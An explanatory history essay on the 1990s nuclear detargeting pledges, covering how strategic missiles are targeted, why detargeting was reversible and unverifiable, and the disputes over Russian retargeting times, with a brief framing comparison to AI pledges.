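# The Nuclear Detargeting Agreements of the 1990s and Their Lessons for AI Pledges

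## How nuclear missiles are aimed and what a promise not to aim them means

In the three nuclear detargeting agreements of the 1990s, pairs of governments among the United States, Russia and China promised to stop aiming their long-range nuclear weapons at each other. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced the first in Moscow on 14 January 1994. China and Russia made the second later that year, and the United States and China made the third in 1998.

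Aiming a nuclear missile is more like changing a setting than pointing a gun. Detargeting it means removing its wartime target setting during daily operation or replacing that setting with a harmless one, such as open ocean. The missile stays where it was, with its warhead attached and a crew on duty. Neither government could check that the other had detargeted its missiles, and either could restore the old targets in seconds or minutes. Governments and companies have recently made promises about artificial intelligence that have some of the same weaknesses.

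### The weapons that the pledges covered

A strategic nuclear weapon is one that can strike another country's homeland from far away. The United States has three ways of delivering such weapons. Its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in underground silos and have a range above 5,500 kilometres. Its submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) can hit similar targets from under the sea, and its bombers carry bombs and air-launched missiles. Russia has the same three, and in the 1990s it also kept some of its ICBMs on trucks and railway cars.

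*Nuclear Weapons Targeting Process* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists the American nuclear forces three years before the first pledge. The 1,000 ICBMs could carry 2,450 warheads, the 592 SLBMs could carry 5,056, and the 293 bombers could carry 5,820 bombs and warheads.

In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, Clinton and Yeltsin promised to detarget their "strategic nuclear missiles" by 30 May of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* takes this to mean ICBMs and SLBMs. The promise did not cover bombers, which by GAO's count could carry more than two-fifths of the American total. This omission mattered less than that figure suggests, because the American bombers were already off alert and a bomber crew can turn back, whereas neither country could order a missile to destroy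 itself after launch. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel's *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) recounts that President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in September 1991 and that the Air Force moved their nuclear weapons into storage soon afterwards.

### From a target list to a guidance computer

Targets are first chosen in a war plan. In the process GAO described in 1991, the president set broad aims for the use of nuclear weapons, the secretary of defense turned these into attack options and objectives, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff added about 250 pages of detail. A joint military staff then did the targeting. Its members picked installations from an intelligence database, such as missile silos, command posts, barracks and oil refineries. They used a computer model to choose the points where warheads should explode, assigned a weapon to each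 point, and timed the attacks so that one explosion would not interfere with the next weapon. Each plan took about 18 months to write, and a new one took effect every 1 October.

Target assignments were specific to the weapon. For each attack option, the staff calculated a "damage expectancy", DE = PA × PD, where PA is the probability that a weapon reaches its target and PD is the probability that it then causes the damage required by the targeting guidance. PA depends on whether the weapon survives until launch, works properly and gets through the defences. For example, if PA were 0.8 and PD were 0.75 (both invented figures), the damage expectancy would be 60 per cent. Planners who needed a higher expectancy could assign a second warhead to the same aim point.

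All this work can go on whether or not the missiles in the field hold any targets, so a government can take a target out of a missile and leave it in the plan. Auditors returned to the subject two decades later in GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012). Defense Department officials told them that the process for producing targeting guidance had stayed virtually unchanged since 1991, although the stockpile had shrunk and the categories and number of targets had changed. The United States made both of its detargeting pledges during that period.

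The plan has to be converted into numbers in the missile's guidance computer before it can be used. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) describes how the only ICBM that the United States keeps in service flies. Its three main stages burn for a total of 180 seconds. A small fourth stage then sends each warhead on its way, and the warheads coast for most of a flight of about 35 minutes. While the engines burn, gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the missile's motion, and the computer works out the missile's position, compares it with the planned path and steers to correct the difference. The computer receives no signals from outside, so before launch it needs data on where the missile starts, where the target is and how the missile performs.

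How early a missile receives its target data depends on its launcher. Jackson (1982), in *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, explained that because silos don't move, the Air Force could calculate the data for a small number of alternative targets in peacetime and store it in the missile. For the first Minuteman, the calculations ran on an IBM mainframe at Strategic Air Command headquarters and reached the missile on tape, according to *Missile Guidance System*, a page on a website about the Minuteman. Submarine missiles held no target data on patrol, Jackson wrote, because nobody could know in advance where the submarine would be when the order came. The crew would transfer the data from the submarine's fire-control computers only while preparing to launch.

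On the Poseidon submarines of the time, each set of calculations covered one circle of ocean. As the boat approached the overlap between two circles, the crew loaded the figures for the next one into a second computer and then switched to it. In other words, American submarine missiles already had no targets set twelve years before Clinton promised that they wouldn't.

Jackson also distinguished "reprogramming", which selects a plan already stored in a missile, from "retargeting", which produces new target data and loads them. A launch order requires only reprogramming if the target is already stored. Loading new data was slower but also routine. About 14 days before a change to the war plan took effect, launch centres sent the new data to the Minuteman missiles by radio or cable. On the day of the change, one centre in each squadron of 50 missiles sent a message that switched them all to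 the new plan. The distinction survives in an instruction from Air Force Global Strike Command (2026), which lists an "operational targeting program" and an "execution plan program" as separate pieces of software for the Minuteman III.

### What "aimed" means

The first Minuteman, of 1962, was aimed almost literally. Technicians had to turn the whole missile in its silo to line it up with its target's bearing. They found north by sighting on the North Star from outside the silo, then carried the angle down into it with surveying instruments. The missile could steer only about 10 degrees off that line, which was enough to choose between two targets. As *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* points out, anyone who knew which way the missile faced could have drawn a line on a map with the target roughly along it.

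In the Minuteman II and III, the missile itself no longer has to turn towards its target. Only a mirrored platform inside the guidance section turns to the required bearing. After launch, the missile goes straight up and then tilts towards its target. In the silo, a Minuteman III set for a Russian command post looks the same as one set for an empty stretch of sea. The launch officers could not tell them apart either, because the Air Force kept the targets secret from them. A missile is "aimed at" a country when its guidance system is set for a target there, and a government that stops aiming it changes only those settings.

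### A missile without a target can still be ready to fire

Detargeting removes a missile's active target. It does not make the missile slow to launch or unable to launch, though the phrase "we no longer aim our missiles at you" can suggest either. Blair and colleagues welcomed the 1994 pledge as a gesture but thought it had little military significance, because commanders could reload target coordinates within seconds.

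Making a missile slow to launch takes other measures, and Blair and colleagues described several. Maintenance crews can pin open the switches that let a silo missile's engines ignite, and nobody can then fire the missiles remotely until someone enters every silo and removes the pins. In 1997, about half of the American missile submarines at sea were travelling to their stations, and their crews needed about 18 hours to reach full alert. Technicians can make a missile unable to carry out an attack by removing its warhead and storing it elsewhere, which would take weeks to reverse. The line between slow and unable is not sharp, since a missile with a pinned switch also cannot fire until somebody removes the pin. The measures differ in how long they take to reverse and how much of that work an outsider could see.

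De-alerting means taking physical or procedural steps that lengthen the time needed to launch a weapon. Its advocates worry most about launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Warheads from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, which leaves a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. On 25 January 1995, almost eight months after the detargeting deadline, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Yeltsin conferred with his advisers by telephone, with the case from which he could order a nuclear strike activated in front of him. About eight minutes passed before officers established that the rocket, a scientific probe for studying the northern lights, was heading out to sea. If he had ordered a strike, the detargeting pledge would not have prevented it, because crews could have restored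 the wartime targets while carrying out the order.

Detargeting helps in a different case, when a missile launches from its silo by accident, without an order. If the missile is set to aim at open ocean, it should land in the water. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis considered such a launch vanishingly unlikely but still thought the measure worth taking.

De-alerting would address the likelier danger, but the American government's main objection has been that it could make a crisis worse. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned in 1998 of the uncertainty that would follow if relations soured and both sides began to put their missiles back on alert. Each side might hurry, and might be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Blair and colleagues relied on almost 600 American warheads at sea, beyond the reach of any attack, to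 deter such a strike. Detargeting avoids this dispute because each side can restore its targets in seconds, which leaves the other no time to exploit the gap. That speed makes the measure weak but also safe to adopt. Brown and Lewis record that the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review kept alert levels as they were while endorsing open-ocean targeting.

No first use is another kind of promise, in which a government commits not to use nuclear weapons, even in war, unless an enemy attacks it with them. Detargeting concerns how missiles are set in peacetime, so Clinton and Yeltsin's declaration described how they would operate their forces "day-to-day". China and Russia made both promises in a single joint statement in 1994.

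### Checking a promise and reading it

Verification means checking that another party is keeping a promise. It works well for some nuclear promises. Satellites can count missile submarines in port, and inspectors under the START arms-reduction treaty could confirm that a missile had no warheads on it. A setting in a computer's memory is harder to check. In principle a government could invite foreign inspectors to read it, but this would be very unlikely. According to the same account of the Minuteman's guidance system, the memory held security codes as well as targets, and the Air Force sent a special team to erase it before even its own technicians could work on the computer. Even if inspectors did read the setting, a later command could change it.

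Within weeks of the announcement, The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* reported that some observers had called the agreement "purely symbolic" and "totally unverifiable", though the article itself predicted far-reaching effects on strategic planning. The observers were right about verification, but that alone does not make the promise worthless. Three terms help in thinking about what else it might have been.

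A confidence-building measure is a step meant to reduce suspicion or misunderstanding without limiting the size of anyone's forces. Advance notice of rocket launches is one example. It failed to prevent the 1995 alarm because the notice Norway had sent the Russian authorities weeks before the launch had not reached the right people.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making. It may be sincere, but a dishonest government can make it as easily as an honest one.

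A costly signal is an action that would set back a state with hostile intentions more than a state without them. Moving warheads to storage comes close, provided the other side can see it, because a government planning a surprise attack would lose weeks of readiness that a peaceful one would hardly miss. Either government gives up almost nothing by removing a target that a crew can restore in seconds.

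The three pledges differ slightly in wording. Clinton and Yeltsin referred to missiles, while the two pledges that China joined use the broader term "strategic nuclear weapons".

| Date | Parties | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | United States and Russia | Strategic nuclear missiles (ICBMs and SLBMs) |
| September 1994 | China and Russia | Strategic nuclear weapons |
| June 1998 | United States and China | Strategic nuclear weapons |

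## How Washington and Moscow came to the pledge of January 1994

The idea of a detargeting pledge came from Moscow, and Washington took two years to accept it. Vladimir Kozin, a senior counsellor in the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, said it began in a small office of that ministry soon after the failed coup of August 1991, in which Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Kozin wrote the Moscow Times article that defended the agreement in February 1994, in his own name rather than the ministry's. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and its strategic missiles, which stood in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, came under the command of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president.

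### Cuts without a treaty in 1991

A few weeks after the coup, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev began cutting arms without negotiating a treaty, in what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Besides taking the bombers off alert, Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles and take tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefields, off its surface ships. Gorbachev answered with similar measures in October, and neither side arranged for inspectors to check the other's cuts.

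Both countries moved weapons to keep these promises. At Camp David on 1 February 1992, Yeltsin reported that all the tactical weapons in Kazakhstan and Belarus had gone to Russia and that the last ones would leave Ukraine by 1 July (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia*, 1992). Bush announced on 2 July that the American withdrawal was complete, and Perkins's *Letter dated 17 July 1992 from the Permanent Representative of the United States* (1992) passed his statement to the UN Secretary-General. To go back on his side of the exchange, Yeltsin would have had to ship the weapons back across a border and persuade a newly independent country to take them.

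### Yeltsin's offer

Yeltsin proposed detargeting in a televised speech on 29 January 1992. He suggested that the United States and Russia each cut their strategic arsenals to as few as 2,000 warheads and agree not to aim them at each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Asks 80% Cut in Warheads for U.S., Russia*. Around the same time he wrote to Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, that it was obsolete for Russia and NATO's nuclear powers to keep their weapons aimed at one another. Andrei Kozyrev, his foreign minister, went further and told journalists that Russian missiles no longer had targets in the United States. James Baker, the American secretary of state, was in Moscow that day and avoided saying whether the United States would do the same.

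Bush avoided the question too. At Camp David three days later, a reporter pointed out that the two presidents had just declared that they no longer regarded their countries as potential adversaries, and asked whether American weapons were therefore no longer aimed at Russian targets. Bush replied that the matter would come up in talks in Moscow. It was two years before his successor agreed to change the missiles' settings to match the declaration.

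On 12 February Kozyrev read out a fuller plan from Yeltsin at the Conference on Disarmament, a 39-country negotiating forum in Geneva. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Urges End of Nuclear Arms Alerts* (1992), Russia and the United States would first stop targeting each other. They would then take the warheads off land-based missiles and store them separately, unload the submarines and keep them in port, and put the bombers' weapons in central storage, with extensive checks against cheating. Yeltsin thought it absurd that the two countries still aimed their forces at each other when the politics had changed so much.

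A White House official told the newspaper that there would be "no way to verify" a change of targets. He was more interested in storing warheads separately, which he considered "more verifiable", though he worried that this came close to abolishing nuclear weapons. Bush had his own proposal, under which both countries would scrap their land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the core of the Russian arsenal, and the United States would cut its submarine missiles by a third.

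When the two governments finally acted, they carried out the part of Yeltsin's plan that this official had dismissed and put off the part he had liked. In the *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), issued that September, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to remove the warheads from missiles due for elimination, or otherwise take those missiles off alert, but only after both countries had ratified START II, a further arms-reduction treaty that never came into force.

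Meanwhile it was unclear whether Russia had already detargeted on its own. Kozyrev had claimed in January 1992 that it had. In February Yeltsin's aides said the work was under way, while a senior military official of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that had replaced the Soviet Union, said it had not begun. On 26 September Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the Commonwealth's forces, told a Russian news agency that the missiles still had their old targets. The interview appears in *Arms Control* (1992), a digest of foreign news translated by the American government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service. Shaposhnikov called retargeting technologically complicated and noted that the United States had not offered to do it either. If he was right, Kozyrev's claim was still untrue almost eight months after he made it, and foreigners found out only because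 Russian officials contradicted each other in public.

### From Vancouver to Moscow

Clinton took office in January 1993 and met Yeltsin in Vancouver that April. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the summit was almost entirely about Russia's economic and political troubles, whereas nuclear weapons and the avoidance of war had dominated earlier superpower summits. According to an April 1993 item in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*, the presidents also began a dialogue on targeting at the summit, and the Clinton administration started to review measures, including detargeting, that could make the nuclear balance more stable.

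A Strategic Stability Working Group run by the Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry handled the details. An American official explained its work to reporters in Moscow on the day of the signing, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994). The group had precursors in the Bush years. A Soviet delegation had flown to the United States for "strategic stability talks" as early as November 1991, according to JPRS (1992), another American digest of translated news.

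The group's members discussed several ways to reduce suspicion, such as giving notice of exercises and lowering levels of readiness. Detargeting was among the first they had worked out well enough to announce. Each side told the other in detail how it would detarget its missiles, and the official called it astonishing that Russian generals would discuss such things with Americans. Since no inspections followed, these conversations were probably each side's best source of information about the other's procedure.

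### Two sentences in a long declaration

On Thursday 13 January, the Los Angeles Times' *At a Glance* listed among the day's news that Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed to stop targeting each other's countries. They signed the Moscow Declaration the next day. The text, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, has one two-sentence paragraph on detargeting. Most of it covers other subjects, including trade, a space station and a new American consulate in Yekaterinburg.

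In the opening sentence the presidents "announced that they would direct the detargeting" of the missiles under their own commands, to be complete by 30 May 1994. Neither gained a right to inspect the other's missiles or ask for evidence, and they set no end date or withdrawal procedure. They named no country in promising that the missiles "will not be targeted" after the deadline, and the White House official took this to mean that neither arsenal would be aimed at anyone. The Russian government has since described the promise more narrowly, as a commitment by the two countries not to target each other.

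The words "under their respective commands" left it unclear whether the pledge covered the 176 long-range Soviet missiles still in Ukraine. The official began to tell reporters who controlled them but gave up because it was "very difficult to say". Most of the officers had sworn allegiance to Ukraine but, by both countries' accounts, still worked closely with their colleagues in Moscow.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the decisions adopted by Russia, the UK and the United States* (2023) classes the declaration as a political agreement that creates no legal obligations, so international law does not govern how either country would end it. At the 1994 briefing, reporters asked why another document signed that day, in which Ukraine undertook to give up its nuclear weapons, was called a "statement" and not an agreement. An official answered that when three presidents sign something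 in front of the whole world, they have made a commitment. But the Ukrainian statement also built on existing treaties and had an annex with specific commitments, while the detargeting pledge had only the presidents' word and a date.

In the other sentence, Clinton and Yeltsin claimed that for the first time in nearly half a century their countries would not operate nuclear forces "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". This is hard to accept even as a claim about peacetime routine, because a country that keeps crews on duty around the clock to await a launch order is presuming that it has an adversary. The claim fairly described the targets in the missiles' computers, but not the rest of how the two forces operated.

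### What each government wanted

The official called detargeting a "strategic confidence-building measure" and said its practical benefit was protection against accidents. He also considered an accidental launch extremely unlikely, so by his own account the benefit was small. He put more weight on how the pledge would show Americans, Russians and other countries how far the Cold War had receded.

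Clinton had also come to Moscow to help Yeltsin. After two years of harsh economic reform, Russians voted against the reformers in the parliamentary elections of December 1993, and the party of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, an extreme nationalist, won the most votes. The National Security Archive (2024) has published declassified American records of the summit. In one, Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, described Yeltsin to Clinton as "arguably your most important foreign counterpart". In another, Clinton advised Yeltsin on how to handle his opponents and win voters back.

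A reporter asked whether Zhirinovsky's success had driven the detargeting deal, and the official replied "Not at all", saying the two sides had discussed such measures for a long time. Yeltsin had indeed proposed detargeting almost two years before the election, and talks had been under way since the spring of 1993. The election could still have made both presidents keener to have something to announce. The official himself called the summit "a very good opportunity", and any voter can understand a promise to stop aiming missiles.

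In his memo, Lake called the Ukrainian agreement, not the detargeting pledge, the "crowning achievement". Ukraine would take the warheads off its 46 most modern missiles within ten months and begin sending warheads to Russia. Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations in return, and the United States would advance $60 million to get the exchange started. The official said that detargeting had "an additional kind of beneficial effect for the Ukrainians". He did not elaborate, but Ukraine was giving up its weapons and had reason to welcome a sign of restraint from the two countries that were keeping theirs.

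Yeltsin wanted to be recognised as an equal. In the meetings he was less interested in particular disputes than in how a Russian-American partnership could reshape the world, and he asked for an official document to formalise the partnership. At dinner he proposed "a kind of cartel" of the United States, Russia and Europe to look after world security. Clinton did not take up the proposal, but detargeting offered Yeltsin a modest form of equality, since both presidents gave the same order on the same terms.

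Detargeting was also cheap. Kozin recalled that a Russian diplomat had argued in the newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta that switching off the missiles' programs would be simpler and less costly than scrapping them. That mattered to a government that was trying to move money out of defence. It also mattered to Yeltsin's relations with his armed forces, because commanders would not have to give up any weapons. When he launched his disarmament programme in 1992, the Los Angeles Times described him as caught between supporters who wanted deeper cuts and an increasingly restive military.

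### The doubts and Kozin's reply

Reporters at the briefing asked whether teams from each country would watch the detargeting. The official said there would be no verification. Asked whether the Russians had objected to verification, the official replied, "No, the issue didn't really come up." Two years earlier, a White House official's immediate response to Yeltsin had been that nobody could verify such a promise.

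To justify the change, the official compared detargeting with the "parallel unilateral activities" of recent years, such as withdrawing tactical weapons and taking bombs off bombers, which had also gone ahead without inspections. The promises were similar in form, but detargeting was quicker to reverse. By his own estimate, crews could put targets back into the missiles "within a matter of minutes", while returning the tactical weapons to Ukraine would have taken longer. The earlier initiatives show that governments can keep unverified promises, but those promises were valuable because keeping them put weapons further from use.

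Russian military and political analysts raised the same two objections, that crews could retarget the missiles at short notice and that nobody could verify the detargeting. Kozin agreed that retargeting could be quick, but he disputed that verification was impossible and outlined a technical scheme for it.

Kozin's main argument was political. He expected detargeting to relieve a constant psychological pressure on both countries. He wanted Britain, France and China to join, which he thought would build confidence among all five nuclear powers and make an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely. He also hoped the pledge would lead governments to rethink deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, which he believed was losing its meaning. None of this answers the critics' point about the missiles. A more sceptical commentary in The Moscow Times, published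 just after the May deadline, concluded that detargeting had done nothing about the threat of an intentional attack. Even so, detargeting could still have eased the psychological pressure, as Kozin expected.

### Britain joins

Britain made the same promise within weeks, when Prime Minister John Major signed a joint declaration with Yeltsin in Moscow on 15 February 1994. According to the John Major Archive's transcript, *Mr Major's Joint Press Conference in Moscow* (1994), Major announced it together with plans for joint military exercises and agreements on culture and double taxation. Yeltsin recalled that when the idea came up during his visit to Britain, people had treated it as a hypothetical question "for generations, perhaps even centuries ahead". The two governments sent the declaration to the Conference on Disarmament, where Kozyrev had read out Yeltsin's plan two years before, and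 the UN (1994) circulated it as a conference document.

British ministers did not claim that much had changed. When a member of parliament asked how the declaration would affect the number of warheads Britain planned to deploy, the defence minister Jonathan Aitken replied that it would have no effect, according to Hansard (1994), the official record of parliament. A year later, Lord Henley, also a defence minister, told the House of Lords that Britain, the United States and Russia had all confirmed that they had detargeted their missiles, and that it was not the government's practice to comment further (Hansard, 1995). In 1996 another defence minister, Nicholas Soames, said that all British nuclear missiles were detargeted (Hansard, 1996).

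Malcolm Rifkind, the defence secretary, had been more careful. Asked in June 1995 what the missiles on Britain's new Trident submarines were aimed at, he answered that the country's strategic missiles had "not been routinely targeted" since 30 May 1994 (Hansard, 1995). "Routinely" served the same purpose as "day-to-day" in the Moscow Declaration, leaving the government free to target the missiles whenever it decided the situation was no longer routine.

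## What changed in the missiles in May 1994, and how fast it could be undone

On 31 May 1994, the day after the deadline, Pentagon spokeswoman Kathleen deLaski announced that the United States had detargeted all its strategic missiles. According to a Defense Department (1994) summary of her briefing, the 500 Minuteman III missiles were now aimed at the oceans, and the newer Trident and Peacekeeper missiles contained no targeting information. DeLaski called the change "an important symbolic point".

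### The American settings

The Peacekeeper, a silo missile with ten warheads, and the submarine missiles Trident I and Trident II could wait for a launch order with no target data in their computers. The Minuteman III needed a substitute target in the ocean because its older computer requires a constant alignment reference, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Vladimir Kozin, the Russian diplomat who defended the agreement in The Moscow Times, wrote that the ocean areas would be far from populated coasts, shipping lines and fishing zones.

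DeLaski's announcement covered more missiles than the order changed. American submarine missiles had carried no target data on patrol since at least 1982, when Jackson described the procedure. The 50 or so Peacekeepers may also have needed little work. Pavel Felgenhauer, defence editor of the Russian newspaper Segodnya, wrote in *Strategic Detargeting*, in The Moscow Times, that they received their targets just before launch. If he was right, the Minuteman III was the only American missile that got a new setting. Those 500 missiles carried about 1,500 warheads, a little over a quarter of the American missile warheads in a count from the late 1990s.

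The missiles also stayed ready to fire. Of the 550 American ICBMs, 468 were on alert, according to a count reproduced in Karas (2001), *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons.

### The Russian settings

Russia's actions are harder to establish. Kozin had written in February 1994 that Russia would withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles by the deadline. Three years later Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former Minuteman launch officer, gave a House subcommittee a less reassuring account. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, warned that without verification nobody knew for sure, then described his own research findings.

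According to Blair, the Russian military had put its ICBMs on what it called a "zero flight plan". The missiles had no active target, but each still held several wartime targets in its memory. The General Staff, Russia's top military command, would reactivate those targets by sending a single order over a computer network called Signal-A from a command post in Moscow, Chekhov, Penza or elsewhere. Within ten seconds, every silo-based missile would be aimed at the United States again. Blair gave no separate figure for missiles on trucks or submarines.

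He also claimed that a Russian missile launched by mistake would switch from the zero flight plan to its primary wartime target at the moment of launch. That target might be Chicago, a missile silo in Montana, London, Paris or Beijing. An American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean.

Felgenhauer had reached a similar conclusion about Russia in 1994 by reasoning from strategy. He argued that American planners had prepared for nuclear war with one country and could fix most targets in advance. Soviet planners had to prepare for war with the United States, Britain, France and China in any combination, so they needed missiles that could be given targets at the last moment. It would seem, he wrote, that all Russian strategic weapons received their targets along with the launch signal, and that Russia "probably had very little to detarget". His hedges suggest that he had no direct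 knowledge of the missiles.

Blair and Felgenhauer agreed that Russia had changed little, but their accounts have different implications for an accidental launch. In Felgenhauer's account, a missile gets its target only with the launch signal, so a missile launched without that signal would have no wartime target. In Blair's account, the missile already stores its wartime targets and would default to one of them.

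The details about Russia come almost entirely from Blair. He made the same claims later in 1997 in an article with Feiveson and von Hippel, so that article is not an independent source. Felgenhauer used the phrase "zero flight task" in 1994 about the American Peacekeeper, so Blair did not invent the idea of such a setting. The claim about reverting to a wartime target matters most, because whether Americans gained any protection from an accidental Russian launch depends on it, and no Russian official has confirmed it on the record.

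### Ten seconds or ten minutes

Most officials' estimates of the retargeting time were vague. DeLaski said "fairly quickly", Kozin wrote of "a matter of minutes", and Karas put it at "within minutes". Only General Eugene Habiger, who commanded all American strategic nuclear forces until 1998, disputed Blair's ten seconds with a number of his own.

In October 1997 Habiger saw Russian nuclear command centres at every level and entered a weapons bunker at Kostroma, a base for missiles carried on railway cars. In June 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Habiger Praises Russian Nuclear Security* (1998), he saw two more missile bases, at Kozelsk and Irkutsk, as well as a national weapons store, a bomber base and a naval base. He came home confident that the Russians were guarding their weapons well, but his figure for retargeting did not come from anything he saw on these trips.

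Habiger's estimate came from his intelligence staff and a telephone call. He told the story in Frontline's *General Eugene Habiger*, an interview for the American television documentary series. In January 1998 he invited Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel to his headquarters in Nebraska, where they argued about how quickly Russia could launch. Blair insisted on ten seconds and Habiger on at least ten minutes. Habiger went home angry, and the next morning he had an interpreter call the headquarters of the Russian rocket forces. He asked the chief of staff, a general he knew, how long it would take to "re-insert the targets", taking care not to suggest an answer. The general said more than ten minutes.

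The wording of the question may explain the disagreement. Jackson's 1982 study distinguished between loading new target data into a missile and selecting a target already stored there. Habiger asked about putting targets back in, while Blair was talking about targets that had stayed in the missile's memory. Both answers could be true. If so, Blair's is the answer that matters in a crisis, because there would be no need to spend ten minutes loading data the missile already had.

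Russia's plans for launch on warning also suggest that retargeting took ten seconds rather than ten minutes. Blair testified that the whole Russian response, from detecting an attack to launching, had to fit into 15 minutes. Detection would take three or four minutes and the leaders' decision another three or four. That would leave seven to nine minutes, which is enough for a ten-second retargeting order but too little for a ten-minute one, unless the crews began restoring the targets before the president had decided.

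If Habiger was right, detargeting had come close to ending launch on warning in Russia. He drew a similar conclusion, telling Frontline that the two countries were no longer on a hair trigger. But in June 1997, three years after the deadline, General Igor Sergeyev, who was about to become defence minister, gave a Moscow newspaper an interview that Karas quotes. He said that two-thirds of the launchers in the missile forces were in constant combat readiness and could launch in "a few tens of seconds". Sergeyev had reason to exaggerate how quickly his missiles could launch, since speed helps to deter an attack, but his figure fits Blair's and is very hard to reconcile with ten minutes.

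### Five dangers

How much detargeting helped depends on how a missile might come to be launched.

| Danger | What detargeting changed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Almost nothing, because crews can restore the targets before they launch | Little |
| Launch on a false warning | A delay of about ten seconds at most, on Blair's figure | Habiger's ten minutes would be a serious obstacle |
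| Unauthorized launch | Little, because people able to launch a missile could probably retarget it too | How well the launch controls work |
| Accidental American launch | A Minuteman III would land in the ocean | How likely such an accident ever was |
| Accidental Russian launch | Nothing, if the missile reverts to its wartime target | The claim that it reverts rests on Blair alone |

A Norwegian rocket set off the best-known false warning of the period in January 1995, and accounts differ on how dangerous the incident was. In Frontline's interview *Bruce Blair*, Blair said the rocket's speed and stages resembled those of a Trident missile, and the radar crews had never seen a scientific rocket like it. Russian procedure allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide on a response, and the confusion lasted perhaps eight minutes. He believed the strategic forces received some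 orders to raise their readiness, though nobody sent the mobile missiles out of their garages or loaded warheads onto the bombers.

Habiger told Frontline that no Russian force changed its alert status. He said the duty officer followed a checklist that required him to contact the president, and that the Russians established within tens of seconds that the rocket was no threat. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1998) agrees with Blair that alert was heightened throughout the strategic forces, but it may not be independent of him. It cites testimony to Congress among its sources, and Blair had told Congress the same thing a year earlier. Robert Bykov, a retired rocket-forces colonel, said in Frontline's *Colonel Robert Bykov* that Norway's notice went astray because the officers at the command post changed shifts every four days and the warning never reached the next shift.

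Karas thought it unlikely that Yeltsin would have launched, because a surprise American attack was so improbable at the time. But he also noted the physicist Theodore Postol's point that, although the rocket was not heading for Russia, a nuclear explosion along its path could have blinded the radars that watched for ICBMs from the United States. A single missile could therefore have looked like the start of a larger attack. None of these accounts depended on where Russia's own missiles were aimed.

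The safeguards against an unauthorized launch also had little to do with targets. Blair considered the Russian controls impressive on paper, and in some ways better than the American ones. Officers in Moscow could monitor missiles in Siberian silos and override an unauthorized launch command, and crews needed special codes to fire. He worried that some of this equipment was breaking down and going unrepaired. Habiger's visits are most relevant to the danger of unauthorized launch. He told reporters, in the Defense Department's *DoD News Briefing* (1997), that any Russian command centre, from the national level down to the unit, could block the launch of an ICBM. The US Navy strengthened its own controls in 1997 by requiring a second authorization before a submarine could launch. The target setting would hardly stop anyone who got past such controls. Blair testified that they could easily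 retarget an American missile, and that a Russian one would retarget itself.

Detargeting therefore clearly reduced only the danger of an accidental American launch, so people in Russia gained the most from it. Americans gained comparably only if Blair was wrong about what a Russian missile does when it launches by mistake.

### Why nobody could check the setting

DeLaski acknowledged on the first day that neither government could actively verify the change. Sergeyev agreed in an interview with Ed Bradley for the CBS programme 60 Minutes. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who was attacking Clinton's use of the pledge, summarised Sergeyev's remarks in a June 1997 debate recorded in the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). By Weldon's account, Sergeyev said that neither country could verify where the other's missiles were aimed. Weldon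 added that a Pentagon report to Congress had reached the same conclusion.

Inspectors can check many other nuclear promises by counting things. *Future Directions in Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Fetter, 1998) gives an example with stored warheads. Suppose a government has left a fraction f of the warheads at a large site out of its declaration, and inspectors examine n warheads at random. The probability that they find at least one undeclared warhead is P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a tenth of the warheads are undeclared and the inspectors examine 30, P is about 0.96, so they are very likely to catch the violation without examining every warhead.

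Sampling works because warheads stay put long enough to be inspected, whereas a target setting can change ten seconds after an inspector has looked at it. Fetter found it "difficult to imagine how changes in targeting could be verified", except indirectly, by watching for matching changes in the forces themselves. He suggested that military leaders discuss targeting and that the two countries exchange more officers. Habiger's experience suggests how much such exchanges can show. In October 1997 the commander of the Russian rocket forces showed him a computer screen that he said listed the location of every weapon in his command. Habiger couldn't read Russian and took the commander's word for it.

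Kozin thought technology could do better and described a scheme in which technicians would fix a tamper-proof electronic tag to each missile's computer. A relay would connect the tag by satellite to a monitoring centre in the other country, where staff could check it without visiting the base. He thought this would work for missiles in silos and on trucks but hardly for those on submarines, especially submerged ones.

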